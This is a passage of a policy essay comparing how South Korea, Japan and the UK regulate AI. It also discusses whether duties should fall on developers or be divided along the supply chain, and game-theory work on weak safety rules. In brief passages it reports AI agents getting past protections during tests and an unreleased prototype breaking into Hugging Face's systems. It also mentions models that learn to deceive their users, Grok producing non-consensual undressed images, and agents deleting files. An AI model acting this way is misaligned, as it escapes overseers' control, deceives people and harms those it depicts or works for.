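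The uncertainty matters most for employers. 이 writes that a company doesn't become an operator merely by using AI for its internal work. An employer that buys the CV tool may therefore count as an ordinary user, with no duties under the Act, even though it decides whom to reject. The EU puts some duties on that employer, and Colorado puts most of its duties on the employer. South Korea relies on the firm that sold the tool and on the country's separate data protection law, which gives people rights over fully automated decisions.

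In August the South Korean government added a set of AI ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines. Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, quotes experts who see them as a declaration of values rather than rules. The government plans to supplement the principles with case studies and checklists that companies can use to assess themselves.

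### Japan asks

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a plan for AI, which the cabinet did that December. The act has no compute threshold, no list of high-risk uses and no fines. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy. If improper use of AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case and give the company guidance or advice. The company can legally ignore the advice, but Japanese businesses are used to taking informal guidance from ministries seriously, so this may be less common than the law's text suggests.

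The government has tried this approach on foreign companies. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after users of the video generator Sora 2 produced clips that looked like well-known anime. In January 2026 it asked X to improve the safeguards on its chatbot Grok. Both requests followed complaints about products whose problems the public could see. The same method seems unlikely to work on an unreleased model, because officials would first have to know about the model.

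Binding law still applies to what companies do with AI. Japan's data protection authority warned OpenAI in June 2023 not to collect sensitive data for training without people's consent, and copyright and criminal law apply as usual.

### The UK leaves AI to existing regulators

In a 2023 white paper, the British government set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had and didn't put them into a statute, so the financial regulator oversees AI in banks and the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices. This arrangement suits the CV tool reasonably well. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited several suppliers of AI recruitment software. It reported in November 2024 that some tools let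 recruiters filter out applicants by protected characteristics and others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names, and it made almost 300 recommendations. The EU's rules for such tools start three years after that report.

British data protection law has since become looser on automated decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act took effect on 5 February 2026. It lifted the general ban on leaving serious decisions entirely to a machine, except where the decision relies on sensitive data. People can still demand an explanation and a human review.

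No existing regulator is responsible for AI models themselves, but the ICO has come closest, because training uses personal data. In 2025 it began to supervise 11 developers, chosen for their share of the British market, the risk that they were breaking the rules and their use of higher-risk data. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). People will get clearer information and better ways to exercise their rights, and the developers will check their safeguards more strictly.

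The ICO obtained this without fining anyone, and it is still monitoring whether the companies keep their word. It also said that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law, and it has taken the problem to the government. The regulator has in effect conceded that some of the world's most-used products may rest on processing it can't easily call lawful.

The ICO has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents got past protections and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", said Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation. Unlike the European Commission, the ICO could ask about the tests without first settling whether the law it enforces covers unreleased models. But its powers are limited to personal data, which had little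 to do with most of what went wrong in those tests.

### The Grok images

The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI to investigate it formally.

In late December 2025, users of X, a social network in the same group as Grok's developer, were asking Grok's account there to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some images showed children.

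Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires services on which users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly. The act applied because Grok posted its images on X, where other people could see them. X soon said it had introduced measures to stop this.

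xAI also offers Grok as a separate app. Ofcom couldn't investigate how that version created illegal images, as Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February. The act covers services where users share content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that only talks to one user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography is outside it altogether. The two versions of Grok could produce the same picture of the same woman, but the act's main duties applied only where the picture could be shared. Ofcom could at most check whether the app kept children away from pornography. It had already opened a case about another AI service, Joi.com, in January, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*.

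Data protection law has no such gap, because editing a photograph of an identifiable person counts as processing personal data wherever it happens. The ICO (2026) opened its investigations into X and xAI on the day Ofcom published its explanation. They cover how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they built in safeguards against harmful images.

The Ofcom and ICO investigations were both still open in October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists no findings. Ofcom had discovered that some users who hadn't proved their age could see pornography on X in certain circumstances. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children to concentrate on illegal content. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and hoped to publish another update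 before the end of the year.

X said within weeks that it had acted to stop the pictures, but the ruling on whether it broke the law has taken more than nine months. X seems to have acted mainly because of public anger, the threat of an investigation and pressure from abroad. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter on 6 October that Ofcom can ask a court to block a site only while the site is breaking its duties. So it cannot get an order against a service that blocks British users when Ofcom takes action, even though the service could return the next day. He asked for orders that work in advance, and suggested letting Ofcom itself demand urgent interim measures. Fines are also hard to collect from companies with no assets in Britain.

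Parliament has meanwhile filled part of the gap by regulating use. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. The offence covers someone who makes such images of a colleague at home with a downloaded model, though the police still have to find out about it. Osborne Clarke reports that the government also plans to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. In September, Ofcom (2026) gave platforms a few weeks to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

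### A British law on models?

The Labour government promised in 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it hasn't published a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants an international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

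Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the BBC a more practical reason for waiting. He thinks a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Developers might skip Britain because it is a smaller market than the EU. But California, which has fewer people than Britain, passed SB 53 and kept its developers, and most leading American developers have signed the EU's Code. Reynolds's worry is more convincing for a law that lets officials block a release than for one like SB 53.

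The UK government has also been seeking some powers over AI companies without an AI law. In October it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In this critical commentary, Smith stresses how much discretion ministers would have. The AI Security Institute now needs a developer's agreement to test a model unless the weights are public. If Parliament accepts the clause, the institute's tests could have some legal force.

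### The same open model in four countries

K3 is a useful test of all four approaches because it is foreign everywhere but in China and anyone can download it. The table shows which of the rules above would apply if a company offered the public a chatbot built on K3, and which would apply if someone ran K3 privately.

| Country | A company offers a public chatbot built on K3 | Someone runs K3 at home |
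|---|---|---|
| China | Registration before launch, or a full security assessment if K3 has no filing; labels | No duty unless the output goes online |
| South Korea | Notice to users and labels; more duties if the use is high-impact | No duty under the AI Basic Act |
| Japan | Government advice; data protection and copyright law | Ordinary criminal and copyright law |
| United Kingdom | Data protection law; online safety duties for some types of chatbot | Criminal law |

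In all four countries, the law can apply to the company even though K3's weights are public. Only the Chinese regulator would examine the company's chatbot before customers used it. South Korea asks the company to assess the risks beforehand, but no one else has to assess them.

Regulators that have restricted a foreign developer of open models have used data protection law to do it. South Korea's data protection authority got DeepSeek to withdraw its app from Korean app stores in February 2025, within weeks of its launch there, because of how it handled users' data. DeepSeek made changes, and the app returned at the end of April. In the meantime, Koreans could still download the weights of DeepSeek's model and run it themselves without sending DeepSeek any data.

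## Should duties attach to the developer, or be divided along the supply chain?

Any rule on AI has to say who must comply. The CV-screening tool involves the model's developer, the software firm that sells the tool and the employer that uses it. Lawmakers could put most duties on the few companies that train the most capable models, or give each company in the chain the duties it can carry out.

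### The company as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for concentrating duties on the largest developers, at least for the dangers of the most advanced AI, such as deceptive models and large cyberattacks. They think neither a model nor its use is a good trigger for those duties.

The computation that went into a model is hard to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, a law has to specify whether the lost computation counts. It also has to specify whether to include the computation another model used to write the training text. States could set different rules, and a company near the threshold would choose the counting method that kept it below. A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability, but that would give developers a reason not to look for one.

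Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a skilled agent that knows little about pathogens is paired with a weak model that knows a lot about them.

Rules on use have other weaknesses. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't detect or repair this, and they may be the people it deceives. Rules on use can also burden far more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that could affect access to a job. On their reading, a company might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A better definition could leave out job advertisements, so this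 is a stronger objection to the Texas bill than to rules on use in general.

One proposal bases the trigger for regulation on the company. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could count spending on computing alone. California and other states already reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, but they use training computation to decide which developers the law covers at all.

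Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what a covered company would have to do, partly because they may disagree with each other. They favour at least some disclosure, which could include how the company tests its models, guards against insider threats and uses its models internally. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with licences and constant inspection.

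A company-based law would also make it simpler to set when a developer must disclose. A law that requires a report on every new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers change their models all the time. Under a company-based law, the developer could report at regular intervals, and in between whenever a decision was likely to add major abilities or serious danger. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a product.

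### Supervising AI developers like banks

American law mainly regulates medicines individually, but it regulates many financial firms as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to where the risk comes from. A manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight if its internal controls fail. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is more like the bank, because its customers depend every day on its security, monitoring and updates.

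The comparison with banks and insurers is good for deciding whom to regulate but weaker for deciding how. Supervisors require banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses, and insurers to hold enough to pay claims, and they can calculate whether a firm does. Nobody has a comparable figure for the safety of an AI company, so its supervisor would have to judge procedures, test results and the honesty of staff.

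A company-based law would have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's spending would have triggered the law whether or not the model was for sale. A supervisor could have asked OpenAI in advance who had the authority to stop a test, and later why nobody stopped this one after the warning on 27 June.

### What a spending threshold misses

Someone who spends $4,400 on removing the refusals from an open model would have to do so more than 200,000 times in a year to reach a $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies won't be enough if models well behind the frontier can help people build biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer to this problem. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure and, if only a manageable number of firms make such models, adding a separate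 set of rules. They warn that limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

This problem may already exist for hacking, if Zhipu's open model did match Claude Mythos Preview by September. American supervisors also can't inspect a company in Beijing, however much it spends.

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its research spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. This seems right. Spending can still be hard to count, since a company like Google has to decide which engineers' pay counts as general AI research. But Google spends so much that the answer hardly matters, and the problem affects only companies near the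 threshold.

Another worry is that supervision favours incumbents, which can afford lawyers and get to know the officials. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a high threshold does the opposite, because the largest companies bear the cost and start-ups bear none. That is convincing for start-ups, but a challenger would take on the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Still, a company that spends $1 billion on research can probably afford a compliance department. A bigger danger may be that officials learn most of what they know about AI from the companies they supervise.

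### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act gives the main responsibility for a high-risk system to its provider and requires other companies to help. For the CV tool, the provider is the software firm. The model's developer must give the firm documentation explaining what the model can and can't do. Annex XII sets out the minimum content, and the Code of Practice includes a form for it.

Under Article 25, the firm also needs a written agreement with each supplier of components for the tool. The agreement must state what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A firm that builds its tool on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 therefore seems to need a written agreement with Moonshot.

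An employer that becomes a provider by using an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs can also ask the chatbot's original provider for help, and that provider must cooperate. But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. It could say this in its terms of service, leaving the employer to write the technical file without its help.

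After the sale, the employer must monitor the tool and pass relevant information to the firm. If it discovers a serious incident, it must tell the firm first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, found that the Act as passed in 2024 doesn't extend this reporting chain to the model's developer. The firm has no specific duty to tell the developer about an incident, and a developer that learns of one has no specific duty to warn its other customers. Developers of models without systemic risk don't have to report incidents to the authorities either.

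Suppose an update to the model makes the CV tool reject applicants with foreign names, and the firm reports this. Fifty other firms may have built hiring tools on the same model and may not hear about the problem. The firm's contract with the developer could require the two to warn each other, but it wouldn't cover the other fifty firms.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers call this limit on what companies can see beyond their contractual partners the "accountability horizon". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users know best what they will do with AI but may not know about faults that someone further up the chain has already found.

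### Does the chain look like that?

Meyers and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argue that the Act assumes too simple a supply chain, in which a developer supplies a model, a provider builds a system and a deployer uses it. A real product may choose between several models for each question, and an agent may call a service that nobody arranged in advance. A small firm can hardly sign an agreement with every supplier. Suppliers may also refuse to sign because they fear liability, even if their component has little to do with safety.

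Some important companies have no clear place in the Act. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run platforms that offer other developers' models, more than 1,700 in Microsoft's case, and could easily pass on warnings and updates to customers. But the Act defines a distributor as a company that supplies AI systems, and these platforms mostly supply models. The Act also fits agents badly, because the deployer sets the goals and permissions while the provider has most of the duties.

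Meyers and colleagues would keep one lead company responsible for checks before the sale, so that several companies don't repeat them. After the sale, they want "accountability across the value chain", with everyone required to share the information others need to comply and to deal with incidents. They also propose a shared incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with protection for trade secrets and clear limits under competition law.

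The database is a good idea because it would warn the fifty other hiring firms. The general duty to share is harder to enforce, since each company can say it didn't know what the others needed, and an authority would have to reconstruct the whole chain to prove otherwise. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, and both would benefit from rules that are flexible about platforms. CERRE says its members bear no responsibility for the contents.

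The CERRE paper also suggests judging a model's systemic risk partly by its number of users, which is easy to measure and hard to manipulate. User numbers would help identify risks such as flattery or misinformation, which spread through popular products, but they would miss a model like Claude Mythos 5, whose developer restricted access because the model was dangerous.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

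Opponents of regulating AI models often want to regulate only the companies that apply the models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that this can make the finished product less safe.

Their simplest game has two companies, a developer that builds a general model and a firm that adapts it for a particular job. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the developer decides how safe to make the model, and finally the firm decides how much safety to add. If either drops out, both earn nothing. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company pays for its own improvements.

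Suppose a product earns €1 million for each point on a safety scale, and a developer and another firm split this equally. Adding x points costs a company €(x²/100) million, so 10 points cost €1 million and 20 points cost €4 million. Without any rule, each company earns an extra €500,000 for each point it adds and stops at 25, because another point would cost more than €500,000. The product scores 50, and each company makes €25 million minus €6.25 million, or €18.75 million.

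Now the regulator requires the firm's finished product to score at least 40, below its current 50. If the developer adds nothing, the firm has to add all 40 points, at a cost of €16 million. The firm still makes €4 million, so it stays in business. The developer's share of the revenue falls by €5 million, but it saves €6.25 million in costs, so it stops investing in safety and the score falls to 40.

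The table gives the results for other rules, with the equal split unchanged.

| Rule | Points added by the developer | Points added by the firm | Final score | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | €18.75m | €18.75m |
| Firm's product must reach 30 | 25 | 25 | 50 | €18.75m | €18.75m |
| Firm's product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | €20m | €4m |
| Firm's product must reach 60 | 5 | 55 | 60 | €29.7m | €0 |
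| Developer must reach 50 and firm's product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | €25m | €25m |

A minimum of 30 changes nothing, because a developer that added no safety would make only €15 million. With a minimum of 60, the developer does just enough to keep the firm from giving up. In the last row, which corresponds to an example in the paper, both companies do better than they would without any law. An informal agreement couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had added its 50 points, the firm would make more by adding only 25. The law holds both to the agreement, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

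Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game there is always some weak rule on the firm alone that lowers safety, however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. How far safety falls depends on how the companies bargain. In the paper's example, they renegotiate the split after hearing the rule. In the units used here, a minimum of 49 then lowers the score by only one point, while the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the firm makes no profit.

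The result depends on the firm being able to do the safety work that the developer leaves undone. If it couldn't, the developer would have to do the work itself or lose the sale. The CV firm can't fix some biases in the model's weights, however much it spends. The game also has only one developer, so the firm can't switch to a rival with a safer model. The result also assumes that customers pay for safety, but employers buy the CV tool while applicants suffer from its bias. In that case, the market may provide so little safety that almost any rule would demand more, and a minimum above the unregulated level can't backfire in this game.

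*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a similar market with one developer and several competing firms. In this market, a minimum for either the developer or the firms never lowered total investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the developer out or make firms stop using the model. One important difference from the game by Laufer and colleagues is timing. Tsoy's developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so it can charge more for a model that saves its customers work. In the earlier game, the companies settle the split before investing, so the developer gets nothing extra for sparing the firm the expense.

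The danger of regulating only the firms that apply a model depends on how those firms pay for the model, and neither paper uses data on real contracts. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. But both papers find that the developer may invest too little in safety if nobody regulates it. In Tsoy's market, the firms would collectively pay for a safer model, but each negotiates alone and the developer doesn't collect the full benefit.

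### Matching risks to the companies that can reduce them

When several parties can reduce a harm, a liability rule that spares one of them gives that party a reason to do too little, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Finding the one party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost is therefore not always enough. The same reasoning applies to duties that start before any harm occurs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that a contract naming the customer as the owner of a system shouldn't by itself make the customer responsible for parts it can't control.

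Some risks are easiest to reduce in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model reproducing sensitive training data, which its developer can prevent more reliably than agent builders working separately. Other risks arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools. The table applies this reasoning to the main risks.

| Risk | Who can best reduce it | Reason |
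|---|---|---|
| A model gains a dangerous ability, such as advanced hacking | The developer | It can test the model before anyone else has it, and limit the training data or access |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test, or a thief copies the weights | The developer, as a company | Only it controls its computers, staff and procedures |
| A model reveals private training data | The developer | One correction protects every product built on the model |
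| A hiring tool discriminates | The firm that sells the tool, with help from the developer | The firm can test the rankings, but may need the developer to correct the weights |
| An agent overspends or deletes files | The firm that builds the agent | It can set limits in ordinary code outside the model |
| An employer uses a tool for the wrong job or ignores its errors | The employer | It chooses the task and the staff who check the results |
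| A customer removes safeguards on a developer's own fine-tuning service | The developer | It runs the computers that do the training |
| Someone removes safeguards from downloaded weights | The developer before publication, then hosting sites and cloud providers | Nobody can recall the copies, but these companies can make them harder to find and run |
| A fault appears only in use | Whoever notices it first, then everyone who uses the model | No company sees the whole chain, so others need a warning |

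The two rows on removing safeguards involve the same change to the model, but the developer's power to stop it differs. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that developers often supply the computers that customers use to fine-tune their models. A law could require such a developer to test the modified model again before the customer uses it. It couldn't require that of Moonshot if a customer downloaded K3 and fine-tuned it on rented chips.

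The AI Act deals badly with bias that comes from a model's weights. If a firm sells a hiring tool built on another company's model, the firm has the high-risk duties but may need the model's developer to correct the bias. Requiring the developer to investigate well-documented complaints from such firms would be much narrower than making it responsible for every hiring tool built on its model, and would make it harder for the developer to leave all the work to its customers.
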